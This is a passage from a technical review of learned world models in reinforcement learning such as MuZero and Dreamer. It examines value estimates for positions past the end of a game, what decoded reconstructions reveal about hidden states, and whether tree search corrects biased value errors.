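How much information the hidden state must hold also depends on whose point of view the network's value output takes. In ipsec's copy, the search flips the sign of a value at nodes where the other player is to move, so each value is for the player whose turn it is. Guei and colleagues publish the values in their tree from Black's point of view, but they do not say whether the network produces them that way. If it does, the correct output after a Black win is 1 at every step, and the network only has to repeat its last output. If the output is for the player to move, the correct value alternates between −1 and 1, and a network that repeated its last output would have a squared error of about 4 at every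 second step. To keep the output correct for ten moves, the hidden state would then have to track both the winner and whose turn it is. The Gomoku model is given whose turn it is at the start, because two of its four input layers indicate the current player.

### Editing what a value network receives

Accurate outputs alone cannot distinguish these mechanisms. A more direct test is to change only one thing in the input and check whether the value changes as it should. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) did this for an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft.

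A Crafter agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. Each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, earns a reward of 1 the first time it happens in an episode. Each unit of health gained or lost adds or subtracts 0.1. The agent learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a policy and a value network but no separate world model. Naderi and colleagues froze a version saved after 10 billion steps, recorded 10,000 new episodes and edited the recorded observations. These observations list the visible map and the agent's inventory as symbols, so they could alter a single item exactly.

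For each edit, they wrote down in advance which version of the situation should have the highest value. In Crafter, an agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues therefore took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond, and created versions with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest of the four values. They tested other rules of the game in the same way:

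| Expected result | Situations | Share in which it held |
|---|---|---|
| a diamond with an iron pickaxe has the highest of four values | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| iron with a stone pickaxe has the highest of four values | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| a ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| visible water adds most value when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| visible cows add most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

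The value network did far better than chance, which is 25% for picking among four versions and 50% for picking between a ripe and an unripe plant. Naderi and colleagues also repeated the tests on checkpoints from earlier in training. The success rates rose as the agent began to collect the items used in the tests.

They conclude that the value network had learned the rule about diamonds and was not just adding value whenever a diamond appeared. The four-way comparison does not quite prove this. Suppose a network adds 0.5 for any visible diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe. It gives the version with both 0.7, the highest of the four values, without having learned any connection between them. If a pickaxe instead lowers the value by 0.2, this kind of network gives 0.5 to the diamond alone and 0.3 to the diamond with the pickaxe, so the version with both no longer has the highest value. Adding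 tools and materials generally did lower this agent's values, which makes the additive explanation less likely.

Comparing the effect of the diamond with and without the pickaxe would test the connection directly. Naderi and colleagues made a similar comparison for water and food. In 98.5% of situations with health at 2 out of 9, visible water added more value when the agent's drink level was 0 than when it was 9. The corresponding figure for cows and the food level was 99.8%. A network that added a fixed amount whenever water or cows were visible could not produce this pattern.

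Their most useful finding for the Gomoku question is that the value network appears to use the agent's inventory as a shortcut. The network's predictions start high in each episode and fall to near zero, as they should, because each achievement is rewarded only once. But the agent has no memory of what it has already achieved, and the inventory could serve as a substitute. Naderi and colleagues tested this by swapping inventories between early and late moments of the same episode. A late inventory lowered the value at both moments in 89.1% of the 10,000 episodes.

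Inventory is usually a good substitute, because an agent with many tools tends to have collected most of the rewards. But it can also lead to wrong values. An agent needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, yet the network typically gave a situation with stone a lower value if the agent had that pickaxe. A value can therefore be accurate across ordinary episodes even though it depends on something that only tends to accompany the real cause. The Gomoku network might likewise depend on who was ahead before the end, and predict the winner correctly because the player who is ahead usually wins.

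The study has several limits. All the results come from one training run. The diamond, iron and plant tests used only moments just before the agent succeeded, so they do not show how the network values a diamond that is still far away. To remove a diamond, Naderi and colleagues replaced it with stone, which the agent can also mine. Swapping inventories can create situations that would never occur in play, such as advanced tools on terrain from early in an episode, where a network's output may be arbitrary.

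These edits show that the value depends on something in the observation, but not how the network stores it. Another obstacle to using the method on MuZero is that a state past the end of a Gomoku game has no observation to edit. Researchers would have to edit the last real board and unroll from there, or change the hidden state itself.

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output without changing anything. Many of them rely on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change and can be misleading for values close to 1. If the network uses the usual tanh function to keep its value between −1 and 1, the function's gradient at a value of 0.995 is only about 1% of its maximum. The value could then appear to depend on hardly anything, even though a large edit would reverse it.

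### Experiments that would decide the Gomoku case

Retraining the Gomoku model with different value targets for steps past the end of the game would show how much of the finding comes from those targets. One set of models would use the game's outcome as the target for those steps, and another would mask them. If only the first set stayed correct past the end, the correct values came from the targets, whereas if both did, the network generalised.

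Changing the number of unrolled steps would be a second check. If the result is the target, training with ten unrolled steps should keep the values correct well beyond the tenth move. If the steps are masked, a longer unroll might still help the model track the game, but it would not teach the model anything more about finished games. Each version would need several training runs, because the ten-move figure comes from a single network. That seems feasible, since the original model trained on one machine with four graphics cards.

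Researchers could then use a probe to predict the winner from the hidden state at each step past the end of the game. They would need to test it on equal numbers of Black and White wins, or it could score well by always predicting the same player. A second probe could predict the positions of individual stones. If the winner could still be recovered when most of the stones could not, that would support the hypothesis that the hidden state carries the result separately.

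Probes would also help explain why the values fail further past the end of the game. If the values are wrong 50 moves past the end but a probe trained on states from that distance can still identify the winner, the states still contain the result and the value network no longer decodes it correctly. If a probe trained on states at the final position fails on those same later states, that would show that the dynamics network had changed how it encodes the result.

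Because the value network may not use what a probe finds, the decisive test is an edit. Suppose the probe identifies a direction w in the hidden state along which Black wins and White wins differ. Researchers could take a state s from a game that Black won and move it along w to where White's wins lie:

$$s' = s + (c_{\text{White}} - c_{\text{Black}})\,w$$

The vector w has length 1, and the two numbers c are the average positions of White's and Black's wins along w. The edit should change the value for Black from about 1 to about −1. If the state stores the result separately from the board, the value should stay reversed over the next few imagined moves while the decoded board stays much the same. If the winning row also disappears from the decoded board, the result and the board share the same part of the state. An edit of equal size in a random direction would serve as a control, because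 any large change might disturb the value.

Researchers can choose games that show whether a network carries forward the result or its earlier assessment of who was ahead. The best are those in which a clearly winning player overlooks a threat and loses within a few moves, because a network that kept its earlier assessment would predict the wrong winner after the game ends. Such games may be rare in a well-trained model's recent play, but researchers could construct them by forcing a bad move late in a game.

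Go could also be used to test whether the network computes the winner afresh at each step. Five stones are enough to show who won a game of Gomoku, so a mostly blurred state could still contain them. In Go, the winner depends on how much of the whole board each side controls, so a network that had lost much of the board could not recompute a close result. Guei and colleagues have already trained a Go model with a decoder. If its values stayed correct past the end of close games while probes could no longer recover the board, the network would have to be carrying the result forward from earlier steps.

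## Whether a blurred reconstruction means the state is not represented

MuZero's hidden states may have kept the winner of a finished Gomoku game while their information about most of the board decayed. The evidence for the decay is the blurred boards that Guei and colleagues got when they decoded those states. But the decoder could also cause the blur, so a blurred board does not prove that the hidden state lacks the information.

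A decoder's success is more informative than its failure. Take a fact F about the situation, such as who won, and let H(F) be the uncertainty about it in bits. A decoder or probe receives the hidden state s and gives a probability for each possible answer. Its log loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, measured on new cases. The information I(s;F) that the state contains about the fact is then at least

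$$I(s;F)\ \ge\ H(F) - \text{log loss}$$

If Black and White win equally often, H(F) is 1 bit. A probe with a log loss of 0.3 bits proves that the state contains at least 0.7 bits about the winner. A probe that always answers "50%" has a log loss of 1 bit, so it proves only that the state contains at least 0 bits, which is true of every state.

### How a decoder can miss information

A decoder may be too simple to recover a fact that the state stores. Suppose a state holds two numbers, each either 1 or −1, which are equal when the ball is on the left and different when it is on the right. A linear probe, which adds up the numbers with fixed weights, can get at most three of the four combinations right. A decoder that multiplies the two numbers can get all four right.

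Guei and colleagues designed their decoder as the representation network in reverse, so it was not especially simple. They did not report whether a larger decoder would have reconstructed the boards more clearly.

The training loss can also lead a decoder to leave out small objects. The Atari decoder produced images of 96 by 96 pixels, or 9,216 in all. If a ball covers four white pixels (brightness 1) on a black background (brightness 0), leaving it out adds 4 to the total squared error. Getting the brightness of 3,000 brick pixels wrong by 0.04 adds 4.8, although hardly anyone would notice. Correcting the bricks therefore reduces the loss more than drawing the ball does.

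Uncertainty makes this worse. If the hidden state narrows the ball's position down to 20 equally likely places that do not overlap, the decoder has three main options:

| What the decoder draws | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| a sharp ball in one of the 20 places | 7.6 |
| no ball | 4.0 |
| a ball at 1/20 of full brightness in all 20 places | 3.8 |

The best reconstruction is a smear so faint that the ball seems to be missing. But if the screen has room for 2,304 such balls side by side, the state still contains about 6.8 of the 11.2 bits needed to locate the ball.

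When the pixel loss also trains the hidden state, the ball may be missing from that state as well as from the picture. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, argue that large irrelevant areas such as the background dominate this loss, so the model uses its capacity on them and neglects small objects that matter for the task. A picture without the ball therefore doesn't show whether the hidden state represents it.

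The decoder also has no real observations of invalid states to learn from, so whatever it draws there is an extrapolation.

In Gomoku, some blur appears even without invalid moves or unrolling. In one sequence of legal positions, Guei and colleagues found several blurry, misplaced stones in boards decoded directly from encoded states. They attribute these errors to the representation network, which they think is less accurate in Gomoku than in Go because the board is larger. The decoder also has to draw the larger board, so it could contribute to the errors too.

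### How a decoder can draw what the state lacks

Conversely, a decoder can accurately reconstruct features that the hidden state does not represent. The walls in Breakout are always in the same place, so a decoder can draw them perfectly without any information from the hidden state. In Gomoku, a decoder that always drew an empty 15-by-15 board would still get 190 of the 225 points right after 35 moves, or 84%. Whole-board accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what the hidden state contains unless it is compared with the accuracy of a decoder that receives no state.

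In positions from early training, Guei and colleagues saw the decoder add blurry stones that were not on the board. Part of the reason may be that the decoder had learned from games between stronger players and drew stones where such games usually have them. But the encoder could have introduced the same error.

A sharp picture can be more misleading than a blurred one. Some decoders generate one plausible picture instead of an average over the possibilities. If the ball were equally likely to be in any of 20 places, such a decoder would draw a sharp ball that is in the right place one time in 20. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes errors of this sort in video generators trained mainly on web videos. In unfamiliar surroundings, the generators sometimes reproduced what was common in their training data or did not follow the agent's actions, so their videos looked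 plausible but were wrong.

### Changing the decoder's weight

Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder's error in the training loss, $\lambda_d$, and trained models with and without the state-consistency loss ($\lambda_c$ = 1 or 0). In Go, they measured playing strength in Elo points, with a model without a decoder fixed at 1,000:

| Go | $\lambda_d$ = 0.1 | $\lambda_d$ = 0.5 | $\lambda_d$ = 1 | $\lambda_d$ = 2 |
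|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_c$ = 0 | 1130.94 | 918.63 | 1088.74 | 947.49 |
| $\lambda_c$ = 1 | 965.14 | 1034.86 | 977.39 | 1040.13 |

In Breakout, they used the game score:

| Breakout | $\lambda_d$ = 1 | $\lambda_d$ = 15 | $\lambda_d$ = 25 | $\lambda_d$ = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_c$ = 0 | 350.90 | 351.47 | 330.61 | 367.12 |
| $\lambda_c$ = 1 | 384.12 | 382.47 | 358.90 | 359.39 |

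The decoded Go boards were clear at every setting. They had misplaced stones only at weights below 1, and only around a ko, where players could keep recapturing single stones forever if the rules allowed it. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The consistency loss also made them much clearer.

The scores show no clear trend in either game. In Breakout, the two best scores came from models with weights of 1 and 15, whose pictures were mostly wrong. The model without a decoder scored almost the same, 383.17. Making the pictures clearer could have lowered the scores at weights of 25 and 35, but without the consistency loss the highest weight gave the best score, so chance is an equally good explanation.

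These pictures came from encoded states, and the agent's score in Breakout is an independent check on what those states contain. Even at a weight of 25, the decoder did not show the ball, yet the agent scored about 359 points. An agent that could not respond to the ball would soon lose all its lives, so the encoded state must contain something about the ball that the agent can use, if only which way to move the paddle.

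The pictures may have improved at higher weights because the decoder learned faster. Guei and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, in which a larger loss produces proportionally larger steps, although they capped the decoder's gradients at high weights. Alternatively, the hidden states may have changed, because the decoder's error shapes them too. To tell these explanations apart, one could freeze a model trained at a weight of 1 and train a new decoder on its states. If the new decoder reconstructed the bricks correctly, the states must already have contained the information needed to do so.

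If the decoder's error did change the states, plain MuZero might retain less of the board than the Gomoku model, or retain the same amount in a form that is harder to decode.

### Playing strength with a reconstruction loss

If blurred pictures meant that the agent lacked information it needed, training it to reconstruct its observations should make it play better. Guei and colleagues compared models with and without a decoder in all five games:

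| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1088.74 | 1000.00 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1048.96 | 1000.00 |
| Breakout (score) | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4528.70 | 3732.80 |
| Pong (score) | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The Elo figures correspond to winning 125 of 200 games in Go and 114 of 200 in Gomoku, counting a draw as half a win. Luck in the games alone would rarely produce the Go result. But luck in training also matters, and the ratings of the Go models in the ablation varied by far more than 89 points. The weakest had a rating equivalent to winning 38.5% of its games against the model without a decoder, and the strongest 68%, with no consistent effect of either loss. One trained model per setting is too few to attribute an improvement of 49 or 89 points to the decoder. The same applies to the 21% gain in Ms. Pacman and the 6% loss in Breakout.

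Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already run a similar experiment on five other tasks. Two were maze-like games that the agent saw as images, Minipacman (a toy version of Ms. Pacman) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The other three, Acrobot (a double pendulum), Cheetah and Humanoid, were simulated bodies whose state the agent received as numbers. Hamrick and colleagues trained full MuZero and two variants that used search less, each with and without a loss for predicting future observations.

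The reconstruction loss left final performance mostly unchanged but sped up early learning in every task except Humanoid. One variant used search to compute its training targets but chose its actions directly from the policy network. In Acrobot, where rewards are rare, this variant did no better than an untrained agent until Hamrick and colleagues added the reconstruction loss. They conclude that without the loss, its model was impoverished in a way that made errors accumulate.

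When performance does not change, the hidden states may already have contained most of what the observations could add, or the added information may have been useless for the task. Scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. The Acrobot result is easier to interpret, because the agent needed something it had not learned from rewards, values and policies. Hamrick and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss made the model somewhat more accurate but did not change how MuZero benefited from planning.

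### Two representations of the same situation

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined the hidden states of a MuZero agent that had learned without a decoder. They used MountainCar, the hill-climbing task, because two numbers, position and velocity, describe the situation completely. The hidden state had only four numbers. They could therefore encode the whole range of possible observations and plot the results in three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most.

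At the start of training, the encoded states all lay in nearly the same place. They gradually spread out until they resembled the original grid of positions and velocities, stretched in some places and compressed in others. The agent learned this arrangement without being trained to reconstruct position or velocity.

The stretching followed the values, with low-value states ending up on one side and high-value states on the other. In MountainCar, two cars can have almost the same position and speed even though one will reach the top and the other will roll back and have to start again. The encoder placed such states far apart. De Vries and colleagues describe this as grouping states by how easily the agent can get from one to another. Because MountainCar has one starting area and one goal, the number of moves between states and their values nearly coincide, so the plots cannot show which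 of the two the encoder follows.

De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful run through the space of hidden states in two ways. For the first path, they encoded every real observation. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and unrolled the model with the same actions. The second path diverged from the first and went through a completely different region. They saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

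In a blog post about the project, de Vries and Voskuil add that the values along the two paths were nevertheless similar, though they give no figures. This is plausible because MuZero's loss trains the value network on both encoded and unrolled states but has no term that makes the two kinds of state match. The model can therefore learn two representations of the same situation and value both correctly.

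This problem affects decoders as well as the distance test. A decoder trained only on encoded states would probably produce nonsense from unrolled ones, even if they contained all the information needed for a good reconstruction. Guei and colleagues reduced this risk by training their decoder on states up to five steps into an unroll. But their beyond-terminal test unrolled the model 40 steps or more, and by then the states may have been unlike any the decoder was trained on.

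De Vries and colleagues expected a mismatch between the two paths to waste data, because what the network learns in one region may not help in the other. They tried two extra loss terms, each multiplied by a weight ω:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = \sum_{k}\left\lVert h(o_{t+k}) - s^{(k)}_{t+k}\right\rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{decoding}} = \sum_{k}\left\lVert o_{t+k} - d\!\left(s^{(k)}_{t+k}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

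The contrastive term pulls the unrolled state towards the encoded one. De Vries and colleagues stopped the term from also moving the encoded state, because the network could then satisfy it by making all states the same. The decoding term trains a decoder to recover the real observation from the unrolled state. Both terms brought the unrolled and encoded paths closer together, especially the contrastive one.

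Neither term clearly helped in Cart Pole. Plain MuZero solved the task in about 75% of cases, and both modified versions did worse at the middle of three weights. In MountainCar, both terms sped up learning, and the contrastive one again had the larger effect, but all versions eventually performed equally well. De Vries and colleagues suggest that extra losses help mainly when rewards are rare, as in MountainCar. Hamrick and colleagues' rescued Acrobot variant fits this explanation.

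De Vries and colleagues also tested how long the MountainCar agents could act without new observations. These "blindfolded" agents observed the environment only at fixed intervals and used unrolled states in between. All versions, including plain MuZero, still solved the task when they observed it every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. With longer gaps, performance fell for every agent except the one with a four-number hidden state and the contrastive term, which succeeded even with a gap of 200 steps, the length of a whole episode. Each curve comes from a single run, so this success may have been luck. Still, the test is good evidence that unrolled states can support correct actions for some time after they leave the region of encoded states.

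### Agents trained without reconstruction

Recent versions of Dreamer are a harder test because reconstruction seemed so important to the original design. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed DreamerV3's reconstruction loss and instead trained the model to predict an encoding of the next image. They tested the agent in Crafter, where the overall score gives extra weight to rare achievements.

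| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP, predicts the next encoding | 16.2% |
| MuDreamer, predicts actions and values | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without its new loss | 3.2% |

The difference between the first two agents was not statistically significant, and DreamerV3 collected more reward in total (11.7 against 9.8). An agent could therefore score well on Crafter without reconstruction, but it needed something in its place. MuDreamer, whose training is most similar to MuZero's, did much worse than DreamerV3, so in this game, at least, learning to predict rewards, values and actions did not produce good enough states. Hauri and Zenke suspect that actions provide too weak a training signal in Crafter.

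Morihira and colleagues also replaced reconstruction with a loss that makes the hidden state agree with the encoding of the current image and keeps parts of the encoding from duplicating one another. On 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, their agent, R2-Dreamer, performed about as well as DreamerV3. They then built five tasks with tiny objects, such as a ball shrunk to one twelfth of its normal size and a pole to one twentieth of its normal width. R2-Dreamer clearly beat the other agents on these tasks, including DreamerV3. This supports their argument that a pixel loss can make a model neglect small objects. It also means that a model trained to reconstruct images well can contain less of the information that matters for a task than a model trained without reconstruction.

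Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, used the method most relevant to blurred pictures. They trained their agent, NE-Dreamer, without a decoder, then froze its hidden states and trained a decoder on them to inspect the agent. Unlike in Guei and colleagues' experiments, the decoder could not influence what the states contained.

In pictures decoded from NE-Dreamer, objects and room layouts stayed consistent over time, while in pictures from DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, task-relevant details appeared briefly and then faded. NE-Dreamer also performed far better than both on four navigation tasks that require memory, though all three had networks of the same size and the same amount of training.

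Bredis and colleagues' result counts against dismissing decoded pictures altogether, since the agent with the most consistent pictures was also the best at the tasks. But the result rests on examples rather than a measured error rate, and a decoder trained on pixels can still miss small objects. An object that faded from the pictures might also have remained in the state in a form the decoder could not use. The agents' poor results on memory tasks make it more likely that they did forget things, but do not prove that they forgot the objects missing from the pictures.

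### Visual quality and success at tasks

In other systems, the agent bases its decisions on the imagined picture itself. Zhang and colleagues tested image and video generators as world models for simulated agents. A planner proposed several courses of action, the generator produced the views that would follow from each, and another component used those views to choose the best one. The tasks included recognising partly hidden objects, finding the place shown in a photo, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm.

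Zhang and colleagues found that good visual quality did not guarantee success. In the recognition task, an agent without a world model was right 50.3% of the time. Adding the video generator Wan2.1 raised this to 58.3%, and training the generator further on pairs of actions and views raised it to 62.6%. With the same kind of training, accuracy with a smaller generator, SVD, rose from 57.7% to 61.0%. They conclude that controllability, meaning how well the generated views follow the intended actions, matters more than visual quality.

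These results suggest that faithful pictures matter more to success than attractive ones. Visual quality was the average of two automatic scores trained to match human preferences, and neither compares the picture with reality. Controllability, the measure that went along with success, was 1 minus LPIPS between the predicted view and the true one. LPIPS measures how different two images look, so controllability was a test of whether the picture was right.

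*WorldArena* (2026) also found a gap between appearance and usefulness. The commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but only limited advantages on measures specific to robots. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), therefore questions the assumption that a higher video quality score means a better simulator.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026), which describes a video model used to train a robot's policy, argues that visual fidelity is still essential in such systems because the generated frames are the policy's main input. In 78% to 94% of samples across eight sets of robot tasks, the final generated frames correctly showed whether the robot had succeeded.

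This argument does not apply to MuZero, because its value network receives the hidden state directly. A mistake that only the decoder makes therefore cannot affect the agent's choice. In a system that plans from generated video, the same mistake changes the input to the decision, so how much a bad picture matters depends partly on whether the agent uses it.

Success at the task does not establish what a model represents either. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls an agent's real-world performance the gold standard for judging its model, but notes that this test reveals little about what went wrong. It calls for research on how measurements of the model itself relate to the agent's performance.

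### What a sound test would require

Researchers would have to specify a fact before they could show that a hidden state does not represent it. A state may have lost a stone in the corner but still encode the winning row, or it may have lost the whole row and still encode which player won. A single score for the whole board would hide these differences, so researchers need to measure log loss separately for each fact.

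Next, researchers should freeze the model and train a new decoder on the kind of state in question. For states ten moves past the end of a Gomoku game, the training examples should also be ten moves past the end. There are no real observations of these states, but if the extra moves go to empty points, researchers can construct the target board by adding those stones to the final position. If a move goes to an occupied point, that point has no correct target, but the decoder can still learn to draw the stones on the other points.

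The new decoder's failure would be weak evidence without controls. The same type of decoder should succeed on encoded states of similar boards, or it may be too weak. More data and a larger network should no longer improve its results. It should also be compared with a decoder that receives no hidden state, because only the improvement over that baseline is evidence of information in the state.

Even if every decoder tried so far has failed, a larger one might succeed. A more direct test would be to check whether different states have merged. Researchers could take two games that differ in a single stone, unroll the model from both with the same later moves, and measure the difference between the hidden states at each step. If the hidden states become identical, no decoder of any size can recover the stone from them.

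How much of the information survives depends heavily on how fast the difference shrinks. If a difference of 1 halves at every step, it falls below the precision of ordinary 32-bit numbers near 1 after about 24 steps, and the information is practically gone. If it shrinks by 10% per step, about 0.005 is left after 50 steps. A decoder trained on earlier states might draw only a blur from such a small difference, while a new one could amplify it and draw the stone clearly.

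If a difference remains, the last check is whether the agent can use it. Researchers could continue both unrolls with many different moves and compare the predicted values and policies. If the predictions always match, the stone no longer affects planning, even if a decoder can still find it.

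## Whether search corrects wrong value estimates

MuZero chooses its moves by comparing averages of many value estimates for imagined states, so it could play well even if many of those estimates were wrong. The errors partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low, but averaging helps little if most are wrong in the same direction. Guei and colleagues argue that planning corrects MuZero's errors by averaging. Jinke He and colleagues instead propose that the search avoids many of the errors because the policy prior keeps it close to familiar moves.

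### Averages of imagined values

Guei and colleagues measured the effect of averaging in Go, Gomoku and Pong. They took N consecutive positions from a game and averaged the network's values for them twice, once using the unrolled states and once using the encoded states. The error is the gap between the two averages:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v^{(n)}_{t+n-1}\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_{t+n-1}$$

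With an N of 1, this compares single values. An N of 15 or 30 stands for a larger search. In Go and Gomoku, the tree reaches an average depth of 15 with about 400 simulations and 30 with more than 10,000. In Pong, it reaches those depths with 50 and more than 400. Read literally, the formula covers only states unrolled once when N is 1. But Guei and colleagues mention hundreds of unrolled steps in Pong even for single values, which suggests that their curves follow one long unroll from the start of each game.

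In Go, the errors of single values grew as the unroll got longer, while the errors of averages over 15 or 30 positions were much lower. Guei and colleagues think the imagined values fluctuate above and below the encoded ones. The trend in Gomoku was similar, except that the errors levelled off at around 0.2. If that is a squared error, like their other value errors, the typical gap is about 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaging over 15 or 30 positions gave almost the same results in Gomoku, because games usually last 30 to 40 moves, so most averages meant to cover 30 positions started too late to include that many.

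In Pong, the errors in individual values also stopped growing, but averaging made no significant difference. According to Guei and colleagues, the imagined values stay consistently above or consistently below the encoded ones.

A simple model of the errors accounts for both patterns. Suppose each value has the same bias b plus a random error with variance σ², and any two random errors have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of an average of N values is then

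$$b^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

Averaging 15 unbiased values, each with a variance of 0.3, reduces the squared error from 0.3 to 0.02 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.16 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A bias of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the squared error however many values the search averages.

The low errors in Go do not show that the network values unrolled states correctly. Like the drift error, this measure uses the network's own values for encoded states as its standard, so it cannot detect errors that encoded and unrolled states share. The test also follows only the moves that the players made. A search tree contains many moves that nobody played, and the value errors after those moves may be larger or more one-sided.

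The board-game results could also depend on whose viewpoint the averaged values use. Suppose the network gives each value for the player whose turn it is, and Black's value is 0.8 in the encoded states and 0.6 in the unrolled ones. Two consecutive outputs are then 0.8 and −0.8 for the encoded states, and 0.6 and −0.6 for the unrolled ones. Both pairs average to 0, which hides the constant error of 0.2. MuZero's search flips the sign of every other value before averaging, so the error would remain in a real tree. Guei and colleagues do not specify which viewpoint their averages use. Their code would be worth checking, because averaging helped in the two games with alternating players but not in Pong.

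### The argument from convergence

Guei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on an older search rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). UCT treats the possible moves as slot machines with unknown average payouts. After n plays in total, of which $n_i$ were on machine i, it chooses the machine with the highest

$$\bar X_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the machine's average payout so far. The square root is a bonus for machines that UCT has rarely tried. As the number of plays grows, the probability that UCT chooses anything other than the best machine goes to zero.

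In MuZero, each "payout" is a value from the network. Guei and colleagues write it as the move's true value $\mu_i$ plus an error $\delta_{i,t}$, so the average after $n_i$ visits is

$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{\delta_{i,1}+\delta_{i,2}+\dots+\delta_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

Based on their measurements, Guei and colleagues then assume that individual errors tend to grow with the number of unrolled steps, and that the mean error $\Delta_i$ tends to shrink as the search averages more values. If $\Delta_i$ goes to zero, the original proof still applies and the search finds the best move. They conclude that MuZero's errors can average to zero, in which case they do not affect the guarantee.

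The conclusion follows if the errors average to zero, but the measurements do not establish that they do. The second assumption fits Go but not Pong, where averaging had no clear effect. An error can also shrink without reaching zero, as the level of 0.2 in Gomoku suggests.

Suppose there are two moves, truly worth 0.6 and 0.5, and their average errors settle at some constant bias:

| Bias on the better move | Bias on the worse move | Final averages | Move the search prefers |
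|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.5 | the better one |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.8 and 0.7 | the better one |
| +0.2 | 0 | 0.8 and 0.5 | the better one |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0.6 and 0.7 | the worse one |

The search can choose correctly even if the errors do not average to zero, as long as the worse move's bias exceeds the better move's by less than 0.1, the true difference in value between the moves. A bias that affects every move equally does not change which move the search chooses, so the one-sided errors in Pong do not necessarily lead to bad choices.

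In the last row, no amount of search helps. If the values have no random errors, UCT's formula gives the following division of visits:

| Simulations | Share of visits to the better move |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25% |

The search prefers the worse move from the start, and longer searches make the preference stronger.

Averaging works best against isolated errors. Suppose a position is worth 0.5 but the network values it at 0.7. The search explores it further because of the high value, and if the next nine values below it average 0.5, the overall average drops to 0.52. But if the value was too high because the dynamics network lost an opponent's stone, the next nine values may be just as inflated, because the network computes every state below from that one and those states may lack the stone too.

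*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) also argues that the errors of different MuZero simulations cannot be assumed to be independent, because MuZero uses one model throughout its search. The paper adds that the search converges to the best policy in the learned model, and that where the model is inaccurate, this policy can be arbitrarily bad in the real environment.

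A theorem for a related planner separates the errors that more simulations remove from those that they do not. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after E simulations the error of the estimated value at the root is at most

$$C_0E^{-\gamma_0} + \gamma^{d}\,\epsilon_V$$

where $C_0$ and $\gamma_0$ are positive constants, γ is the discount factor, d is the maximum search depth and $\epsilon_V$ is the largest error of the values at the ends of the branches. The first term goes to zero with more simulations, but the second stays. With a discount of 0.997, which Guei and colleagues used for Atari, and a depth of 15, about 96% of $\epsilon_V$ remains. The bound also measures the error against the best value in the learned model, so any difference between the model and reality comes on top of it.

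Looking further ahead can make decisions worse even when the search uses the exact rules. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) traces this finding to 1980s studies of artificial games. A later analysis by Nau and colleagues found that the effect was strongest in games with many possible moves, little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions, and an evaluation with only a few distinct values. The effect was not widespread in real games, but it could occur in some chess endings and other sub-games, and in variants of the board game Kalah.

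### Playing strength with larger searches

If search corrects errors, larger searches should make an agent stronger, or at least not weaker. Guei and colleagues tested their five models with different numbers of simulations per move, comparing performance with that at 400 simulations. Performance improved with more simulations in Go and Gomoku, stayed the same in Pong, and got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman after a few thousand simulations. The researchers suggest that accumulated value errors eventually harmed the search in the last two games.

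The flat curve in Pong is weak evidence about errors, because the agent already achieves the best possible score with a small search. The improvement in the board games is better evidence, but it does not show that the search corrected wrong values. A longer search can also find tactics that a shorter one misses, and this benefit could outweigh the harm from wrong values.

Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a more informative test in Go, comparing MuZero's learned model with AlphaZero's exact rules. They gave both programs up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the 800-simulation searches used in training. MuZero matched AlphaZero across this range, so the errors of its learned model weakened its play little or not at all overall, even in searches much larger than those used in training. The comparison does not detect errors that the two programs share, such as a wrong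 value estimate for a real position.

Schrittwieser and colleagues' Atari results resemble those for Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Across 57 games, the average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined a little. They think the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, when it followed only its policy network. In such games, an agent can play well despite wrong values deep in the search tree because it relies little on search.

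### What planning adds at decision time

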